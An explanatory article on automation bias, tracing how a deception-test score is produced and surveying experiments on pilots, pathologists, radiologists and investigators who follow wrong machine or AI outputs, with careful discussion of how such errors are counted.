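# Automation bias and human error when investigators use machine measurements

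## What is automation bias, and where does it enter an investigation?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare, but investigators now face the same problem. They search fingerprints and faces by computer, test drivers' breath, and in some places test job applicants with an eye tracker. Each method produces a machine-derived measurement, which is a number, match or verdict that a device or program computes from raw data and a person then uses as evidence.

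Suppose an investigator is looking into a theft of cash from an office. One employee has taken a computerised deception test that measures her eyes, and the report marks her "deceptive, 94%". Every machine-derived measurement goes through eight steps in some form: signal, cleaning, features, score, decision threshold, report, human reading, and decision. Somebody makes a choice at each step, and the printed result shows none of those choices.

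### From signal to decision

Suppose the employee took the ocular-motor deception test, which infers lying from pupil size and reading behaviour while a person answers true/false statements. Its premise is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (Kircher and Raskin, 2016) describes the procedure. Kircher and Raskin helped develop the test and disclose a financial interest in Converus, which sells it. In the standard version, the employee goes through 48 statements five times. A third of the statements are about the stolen cash, a third are about another offence and a third are neutral.

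The signal is a stream of gaze positions and pupil diameters, which the developers recorded with trackers that took either 30 or 60 samples a second. The effect they were looking for is very small. In one mock-crime experiment, where some volunteers commit a staged theft and then deny it, the pupil changed on average by less than a tenth of a millimetre. *Lyin’ Eyes* (2012), by Cook, Hacker and colleagues, introduced the test. In its first experiment, the researchers could not track 27% of the people who came forward, for reasons such as pupil size and eye shape. The researchers excused these people, but an investigator with only one suspect cannot replace that person with someone whose eyes are easier to track.

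To clean the data, the program next has to find the fixations, the short periods when the eye stays nearly still on one spot. Cook and colleagues started a fixation when six samples in a row fell within half a degree of visual angle, which takes a tenth of a second at 60 samples a second. They deleted any fixation longer than one second as an artefact. The deletion rule is reasonable and has precedent in research on reading, but if the employee stares at one word for a second and a quarter, it removes that stare from the fixation data.

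Throwing out whole recordings is a bigger choice of the same kind. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection*, tested 39 volunteers with both an eye tracker and a polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin. Twenty of the volunteers had committed a mock theft. An examiner saw deep breathing and hand movements in some of the polygraph charts and removed five. The polygraph got 30 of the remaining 34 people right, or 88%. Those 30 would be 77% of all 39 volunteers.

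The program uses the cleaned data to compute features such as the size of the pupil's response, the number of fixations per character and the time spent rereading. It then subtracts the employee's reactions to statements about the other offence from her reactions to statements about the cash. Somebody had to pick that other offence. Kircher and Raskin think this is hard in a criminal case, because the two accusations must both look plausible and must not overlap, and they consider the test better suited to screening applicants than to investigating a specific crime. Cook and colleagues predicted that guilty people would spend longer on the incriminating statements, but found that they spent less time on them. The team kept the measures and changed the explanation, proposing that liars work harder to answer quickly. Later experiments found the same pattern, so it is probably not a fluke, but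 the team adopted fast reading as a sign of guilt only after seeing the data.

The score is a weighted sum of the features, z, which logistic regression converts into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reading of 94% corresponds to a z of about 2.75. The developers set the weights using data from people whose guilt they already knew or assumed, so the choice of those people affects every later score. The choice of formula also matters. Celniak and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, programs that learn to sort cases into groups, on the same eye recordings. In the final comparison, one classified 95% of the volunteers correctly, another 74% and the third 64%.

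The next step is to set the decision threshold, the score at which a reading counts as positive. Kircher and Raskin set theirs at a probability of 0.5. Celniak and colleagues used a points system for a polygraph concealed information test, which checks whether a person reacts differently to a true detail of the crime than to plausible alternatives. Each of four crime details earned two points if it provoked the strongest reaction in its set and one point if it provoked the second strongest. A total of five meant guilty and four meant innocent. Neither rule allowed an inconclusive result, so under the points system one slightly weaker reaction to one picture could change the verdict from guilty to innocent.

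People also designed how the report presents the result. The form that Converus supplies with its commercial version, EyeDetect, gives a credibility score from 1 to 99, where 49 or below indicates a deceptive response and 50 or above a credible one. Two people whose scores differ by one point can therefore receive opposite verdicts, although, according to the form, scores near either end make the verdict more probable. A high score on this form favors the employee, the reverse of the scale in the hypothetical report.

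The last two steps are left to the investigator, who first has to interpret the 94%. It could be the model's estimate for this employee, the share of all examinees whom the test classifies correctly, or the chance that she took the money. The formula computed only the first of these, and the estimate's reliability depends on how closely she resembles the people whose data set the weights. The investigator then has to act on the reading by questioning her again, searching her desk, or continuing to look at everybody else. Celniak and colleagues see a use for eye tracking at the start of an inquiry, to narrow the group of suspects, and write that a result could never be the sole evidence of anyone's guilt. Automation bias enters at these two steps, when the investigator treats the figure as the end of the inquiry.

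### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define the bias in much the same way, add that people discount information that contradicts the machine, and list a preference for mental shortcuts among its causes. They also say that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

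Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong. The investigator would make one by arresting the employee because of the 94%, even though door records show that she left the building an hour before the cash disappeared. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a colleague took the cash, but nobody looked at his bank deposits because the same test had marked him as credible. Omission errors are much harder to discover afterwards, because a wrongly arrested person will complain, but no one is there to complain about a lead that nobody followed.

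An investigator can show automation bias and still reach the right answer. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, make this point about bias in general. Bias changes how much weight a person gives the evidence, but it changes the conclusion only if that weight crosses the person's own threshold for deciding. It may therefore decide a close case but make no difference when the evidence is strong. An investigator who never checks the machine will be right whenever the machine is right, so the habit is easy to miss until the machine makes a mistake.

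Contextual bias is distinct from automation bias, though the two often occur together. It arises when case information that is irrelevant to a judgment, such as a suspect's record, distorts that judgment. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The influence came from case information rather than a machine. In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka tested the two biases separately by giving volunteers two simulated face searches. In one, each possible match came with a made-up confidence score from the software, to test for automation bias. In the other, each came with biographical information, such as earlier convictions, to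 test for contextual bias. Many real face-search programs show the score and the biographical information together, so an examiner who picks the wrong person may have been influenced by either.

Instrument error happens before anyone reads the result. Kircher and Raskin report that in unpublished pilot work their test did not work on poor readers, apparently because the effort of understanding the statements masked any effect of lying. If the employee reads badly, her score may be worthless, and that is a fault of the measurement however careful the investigator is. Relying on the 94% becomes automation bias if the investigator knows that she reads badly or could easily have found out. A commission error requires both a wrong output and a person who accepts it.

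### What the percentages measure

People often confuse four terms that describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, here guilty people, that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases, here innocent people, that it clears. In the mock-crime experiments that Kircher and Raskin pool, the standard test flagged 82% of the guilty and cleared 84% of the innocent when the developers checked it on people whose data they had not used to build the formula.

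The base rate is the share of those tested who are true cases. In a laboratory, the researchers set it by deciding how many volunteers will steal, usually about half. In an office with forty staff and one thief, it is one in forty. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person whom the test flags is a true case, which is what the investigator wants to know. Calculating it requires the base rate as well as the sensitivity and specificity, because a test that wrongly flags a modest share of a large innocent group can easily flag more innocent people than guilty ones. The 94% has the same problem. A formula trained on groups in which about half the people were guilty has that proportion built into its probabilities, but in the office only one person in forty is guilty.

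### Three degrees of reliance

How much an investigator can check also depends on how the work is divided between person and machine. In 2010, the psychologist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin distinguished three degrees of reliance on technology, which Dror and Wertheim summarise with examples. At the lowest degree, technology only saves effort, as when a person stores information on a computer instead of memorising it, or uses a calculator instead of doing the sum. The person could have done the job unaided and can still redo it if the answer looks odd.

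At the middle degree, the expert and the machine work as partners, each doing something the other cannot. In an x-ray diagnosis, for example, the machine produces an image of what the unaided eye cannot see, and the doctor interprets it. At the highest degree, the machine in effect makes the meaningful judgment, and the expert has a secondary role. In a breath test for alcohol, the instrument produces a result with little human intervention.

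Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, adopts this scheme and calls the three modes offloading, collaborative partnership and subservient use. The last label changes the meaning somewhat. Dror and Mnookin place the breath test in the highest degree because of what the instrument does, whereas Hefetz describes people deferring to the output and no longer scrutinising it. On Hefetz's reading, a tool can move from one degree to another when people use it differently, even if the machine stays the same.

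Automation bias can enter an investigation through a fingerprint search. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) searches a print against a database, which may hold tens of millions of prints, and returns a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity. A human examiner then compares the candidates with the print from the crime scene and decides whether any of them matches. Officially, the examiner and the system are partners, and Dror and Wertheim quote a saying from the field, "Latent examiners make idents, not AFIS". They tested whether the ranking still influences examiners.

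The deception test in the office case is closer to the breath test. A computer gives the instructions, presents the statements, records the eyes and produces the verdict, all in about 40 minutes. But a blood sample can confirm or refute a breath reading, and there is no comparable second measurement for a lie. To check the 94%, the investigator has to look outside the test, to the door records, the bank deposits and the people who were in the building that day.

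## Why do people trust automated readings too much?

An investigator with a report marked "deceptive, 94%" could check the door records in a few minutes. People in that position often don't check, or they check and follow the machine anyway. Researchers offer four main explanations, which overlap but predict different mistakes, so experiments can partly separate them.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka think people use automated readings as a mental shortcut. People tend to spend as little effort on a decision as they can, and a ready-made answer saves them from gathering evidence. If Mosier and Skitka are right, most people who follow a wrong reading have never seen the contrary evidence and would use it if someone showed it to them. The definition quoted earlier comes from *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

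A second explanation concerns attention. In 2010, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine, both stem from attention and trust. In their account, busy people shift their attention from the raw data behind an automated reading to tasks that no machine is handling. Errors should therefore increase with workload, and a person may even look at a gauge without taking it in.

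Someone who trusts a machine too much may instead see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, believing that the machine is the better judge. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Participants trusted the aid more after the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

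Finally, overriding a machine can take extra work or invite blame. If this explanation is right, people will reject fewer readings as the work or the risk of blame increases, whatever they believe about the machine. A decision aid may also make its user feel less responsible for the outcome. Cummings raises this danger in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, mainly in relation to military systems.

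### The flight-simulator experiments

The early evidence came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six,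 and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

The students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

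Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called for "alarm bells" about cockpit design, but the overall scores are less alarming. Across all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided students to 83.68. Always following the aid would have given a score of 88, so the aided students did hardly better than the aid alone. They caught between five and six of its twelve failures but responded incorrectly to about five of the events it had announced correctly.

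Excessive trust does not fully explain these results. Afterwards, the aided students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they made errors by following an aid that they underrated. But students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), and so did those who felt that they could hand responsibility to it (0.66). They answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

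A second experiment used the same simulator with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. They followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions on average. Having a partner made no measurable difference, so a second officer looking at the same screen may offer less protection than one would expect. Neither training students to verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen had a measurable effect. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 against 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

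Skitka then asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction have failed to check or have checked and discounted what they saw. Across three written scenarios, 200 students imagined a computer and a set of gauges disagreeing about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. The researchers told them how often each source was right. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer in any scenario, and in the aircraft scenario they generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from a failure to check, which supports the shortcut explanation. But the scenarios gave students reliability figures for each piece of evidence, side by side, and investigators usually don't have these.

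The car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action. When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to shut down the reactor, students leaned towards whichever one indicated a shutdown. A fingerprint match or a failed deception test is also a reason to act, so some apparent trust in machines may be a preference for action.

### When rejecting the machine takes work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effort explanation directly in *Bias in the Loop*, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written all the figures themselves to control the mistakes. When a figure was wrong, half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type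 in the right one.

The workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones, as the effort explanation predicts. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and they judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% in the other group. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as age and time spent. The extra work seems to have made workers less likely to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong. A laboratory would create a similar imbalance if it required a written justification for rejecting a computer's match but none for accepting it.

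About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study's design favoured them, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily make people less accurate.

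Some mistakes probably had little to do with trust or effort, because a person who doesn't know enough to check a reading can accept a wrong one even when they are suspicious of it. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which a suggestion contained a misspelt number, such as one with swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. All the workers saw suggestions, so the results don't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them.

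### What raises or lowers the bias

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants and identified trust and task complexity as the main drivers of automation bias. People also relied more on the machine when they had a heavy workload or saw its answer before forming their own. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, for example, people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before making their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

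Romeo and Conti regard professional experience as the most important protection, but their own evidence is mixed. Senior executives choosing research investments relied too heavily on an AI adviser because it seemed objective. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet relied on it anyway. In a study of mammograms, less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Mosier's 1998 study found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Expertise may help people recognise a wrong answer without helping them notice a missing one.

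The findings on time pressure also conflict. In a study by Cao and colleagues, people with less time for their final decision moved closer to the AI's answer, but on a spatial reasoning task they resisted it even when hurried. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, their errors were larger under time pressure, which a count of how many people followed the wrong advice would not show.

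Findings also differ on whether first impressions affect how people use a system. In one reviewed study, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on how people treated the next seven.

There is only weak evidence that making people accountable reduces their overreliance on automation. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly, but warning them about possible AI errors did. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did more checking, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

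Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, 124 police officers received AI recommendations on scenarios involving burglaries, cash-machine robberies and stabbings. They were more likely to accept a recommendation that agreed with their own judgement. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Romeo and Conti object that such studies overlook people who follow wrong advice despite expressing reluctance. Even so, confirmation bias may lead a detective who already suspects the employee to accept the 94% without checking and to dismiss a reading that clears her.

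The choice of participants may also exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that many participants had little reason to check. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for accuracy and found no improvement, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the top tenth, so we can learn little from it about detectives whose careers are at stake.

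### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by how a person treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, a person follows a machine's output, or lack of output, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. The bias is strong if the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The investigator in the office case shows weak bias by arresting the employee without opening the door records. It would be strong bias if the investigator read the records, saw that they cleared her, and still arrested her, believing the machine must have detected something.

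The shortcut and attention explanations mainly account for weak bias, and excessive trust accounts for strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias in serious matters as negligence, because the person should have looked. They fault strong bias for deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

Both definitions require that the person could realistically have used the contrary evidence. Someone trained for the job must have been able to recognise the contradiction with effort. If an office gives an examiner too many cases to check, the resulting errors are not automation bias under either definition. This distinction can be hard to apply afterwards, since a case file may show that a document was available but not whether anyone had time to read it.

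The best evidence their paper gives for strong bias is a money game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants saw how a partner had behaved in earlier rounds, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Failure to check cannot explain this result, because these people had already formed a judgement and went against it. Skitka's students showed no such preference for the computer, perhaps because they knew how reliable each source was.

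### When deferring to the machine is rational

One objection is that much of this behaviour is not bias. If a machine is usually right and a person is unsure, following the machine may be sensible, even against that person's own judgement.

Deferring to a program can be reasonable when it is more accurate than the examiner. Suppose that an examiner gets 70% of comparisons right and a program gets 90% right, that both possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the examiner and program make mistakes independently. The program will be right and the examiner wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of comparisons, and the reverse will happen in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When they disagree, the program will be right 27 times out of 34, or 79% of the time. An examiner who always defers will discard a correct judgement in about one disagreement in five, but will be right in 90% of comparisons instead of 70%.

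A pattern of discarded correct judgements is therefore better evidence of bias than a single case, which is not proof. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment adopted the AI's estimate over their own 67 times, which improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. The numbers are small, but if the AI were clearly the better judge, deferring to it should have helped more often than it hurt.

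Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that they cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonable amount of time. A well-maintained breath-test instrument could meet that standard, since a police officer cannot measure alcohol by looking at a driver. But the researchers reject the idea that a person's lack of confidence is enough to justify deference. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, but an AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes, but defers because the AI has usually been right. Its general accuracy is a poor reason to follow it in cases where the officer knows it is weak.

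The calculation also fails if the person's errors and the machine's are not independent. A smudged fingerprint can cause both the search program and the examiner to make errors, and an examiner who has seen the program's answer first is not giving an independent opinion. A good average also doesn't justify ignoring clear evidence in a particular case. The students with the automated aid did better over 100 events, but they had no good reason to follow it when a gauge they knew was accurate showed that it was wrong.

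Deferring to a machine may also be rational for a person even when it leads to a worse decision. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour especially well but preferred to use them anyway, because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, because people can defer to a machine without believing it. Teaching these people about the tools' weaknesses would probably change little, because many already know about them.

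### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or avoid an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make an error, even when it performs better than people do. Dietvorst and colleagues documented this in 2015, and later research suggests that people give more weight to a machine's failures than to its successes. A detective embarrassed by one false match could ignore the next match, even though it is correct and the program's overall record has barely changed.

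Aversion and automation bias can occur in the same setting, and the balance between them depends partly on how much people know about AI. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, included in Romeo and Conti's review, 9,000 people identified aircraft with advice from an AI. Those who knew the least about AI tended to distrust the advice, while those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, apparently because they overestimated their own understanding. Those who knew the most struck the best balance.

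## How often do experts follow a wrong machine?

Published estimates range from less than 1% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count. An expert and a machine can reach the same wrong answer independently, so matching answers don't prove that the expert followed the machine. In the cleanest measure, researchers record each person's judgement before and after they see the machine's output, then count how often a correct first judgement changed to the machine's wrong one.

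When an expert follows a machine's wrong advice, medical researchers say the expert has accepted a negative consultation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed this as a measure in *Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Most of the research they found reported that decision aids improved performance overall, but often overlooked the new errors the aids introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms, so if people working alone get one decision in five wrong, people given wrong advice get about one in four wrong.

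### Switching, agreement and accuracy

Suppose a fingerprint examiner compares 100 pairs of prints and gets 70 right. She then sees a program's answer for each pair and may change her own. She corrects 15 mistakes but abandons five correct judgements for the program's wrong ones, so she finishes with 80 right. A study that measured only accuracy would show a gain of ten points but would miss that a quarter of her remaining 20 errors came from following the program.

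A drop in accuracy when the program is wrong can overstate how much it influences the examiner. If the program fails mainly on smudged prints, she will do worse on the pairs it gets wrong even if she never looks at its answers, because smudged prints are harder to compare.

The rate at which she switched also depends on the denominator. Her five switches are 5% of all her comparisons and 7% of those she first got right. But if the program contradicted a correct judgement only ten times, she switched in half of those cases. This last figure is the best guide to how she would respond to a false match, but researchers rarely collect the data needed to calculate it. Of the 45 studies that Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, seven measured switching and only two measured how often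 people agreed with wrong advice.

The rates can be far apart in real data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician could revise it after seeing the choice of CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In six of those 23 cases CORA had the right answer, so the physicians can't have been following it. The other 17 make up 2.3% of all 736 decisions. But wrong advice could lead a physician to give up a right answer only in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the 17 make up 35% of those.

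Counting how often experts agree with a wrong machine, instead of how often they switch to its answer, can overstate the machine's influence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93 (78%). But in 81 of those 93, the unaided diagnosis had already been wrong. The pathologists switched from right to wrong in only 12 cases, or 0.2% of all the aided diagnoses. Since at least 81 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were wrong, at most 39 were right, so the pathologists abandoned at least 31% (12 of 39) of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. That is close to the 35% for CORA, although the specialty and the kind of AI were different.

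### An experiment with pathologists

The tumour-cell experiment from the previous section used the same count. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

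The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), someone who had been on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Goddard and colleagues had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. Overall, the AI still reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

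These errors were larger under time pressure but not more frequent. There were 19 switches in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, and their average error was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Because there were so few cases, the researchers reported these figures only as a description, and the difference could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that a countdown is an odd substitute for the pressure of a backlog.

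Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on a later estimate, and it can occur without turning a right answer into a wrong one. They fitted a regression that predicted each person's final estimate from two things:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. Leaving out the constant, the formula predicts a final estimate of about 29%. If the true figure is below 25%, this counts as automation bias, because her estimate has crossed the 25% threshold. If her first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, the formula predicts about 48%. The AI has raised her estimate by eight points, but she was already above the threshold, so a count of switches would not include this change.

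The weight people gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. It was 0.74 when the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. People could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but couldn't ignore the bad advice altogether. Some of this shift toward the AI's estimate is sensible, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error.

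The main weakness is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. Pathologists often disagree with one another about tumour-cell percentages, and a pathologist's own estimates probably change after two weeks. Some of the 38 switches may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in estimates near 25%. Even without the AI, second estimates would also have tended towards its figure whenever that figure was close to the truth, which would inflate the 0.44.

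### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues found some of the largest falls in accuracy in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These falls are measured against accuracy with right suggestions, so they include both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of help from right ones.

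Comparing wrong advice with no advice isolates the harm of the advice and shows a smaller effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment for acute respiratory failure 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI.

Physicians also do worse when given wrong advice, even if they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic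 reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Its first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large. They also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone.

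### What makes wrong advice persuasive

How a machine presents its answer can matter a great deal. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw the output of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct.

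| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

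Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the ranked list did worst, and they usually gave its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering anything that isn't on it. A fingerprint examiner with a candidate list from an AFIS search could make the same mistake.

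GPT-4 made between four and seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases, so a few unusually convincing errors could have raised the figures for the list. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the table shows how often they agreed with it, but not how often it changed their minds. The lung trial showed that agreement can be much more common than such changes.

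Apparent evidence may persuade experts even more than a list does. The physicians in the CORA experiment judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. When CORA was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's in 77% of cases if they saw support, and in 34% if they saw none. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can concern the right disease without establishing the diagnosis. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the citations, so these differences may have arisen because physicians who already found an answer plausible read its citations more generously.

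Experience gives some protection against following a wrong machine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had harmless features that the AI marked as aneurysms. On those scans, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of x-ray interpretation, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

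The evidence on experience is as mixed in the review by Jackson and colleagues as in Romeo and Conti's. Five of its ten studies found that experts accepted an AI's recommendations less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship between expertise and acceptance. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which rules out the aneurysm study, the pathology experiment and Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

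People can also read the evidence correctly and still act on the machine's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging experiment with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee classified the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, the trainee still changed the patient's recommended management to match the AI. A detective could recognise that a face match is weak and still bring the person in for questioning. A study that recorded only the detective's opinion of the match would miss this.

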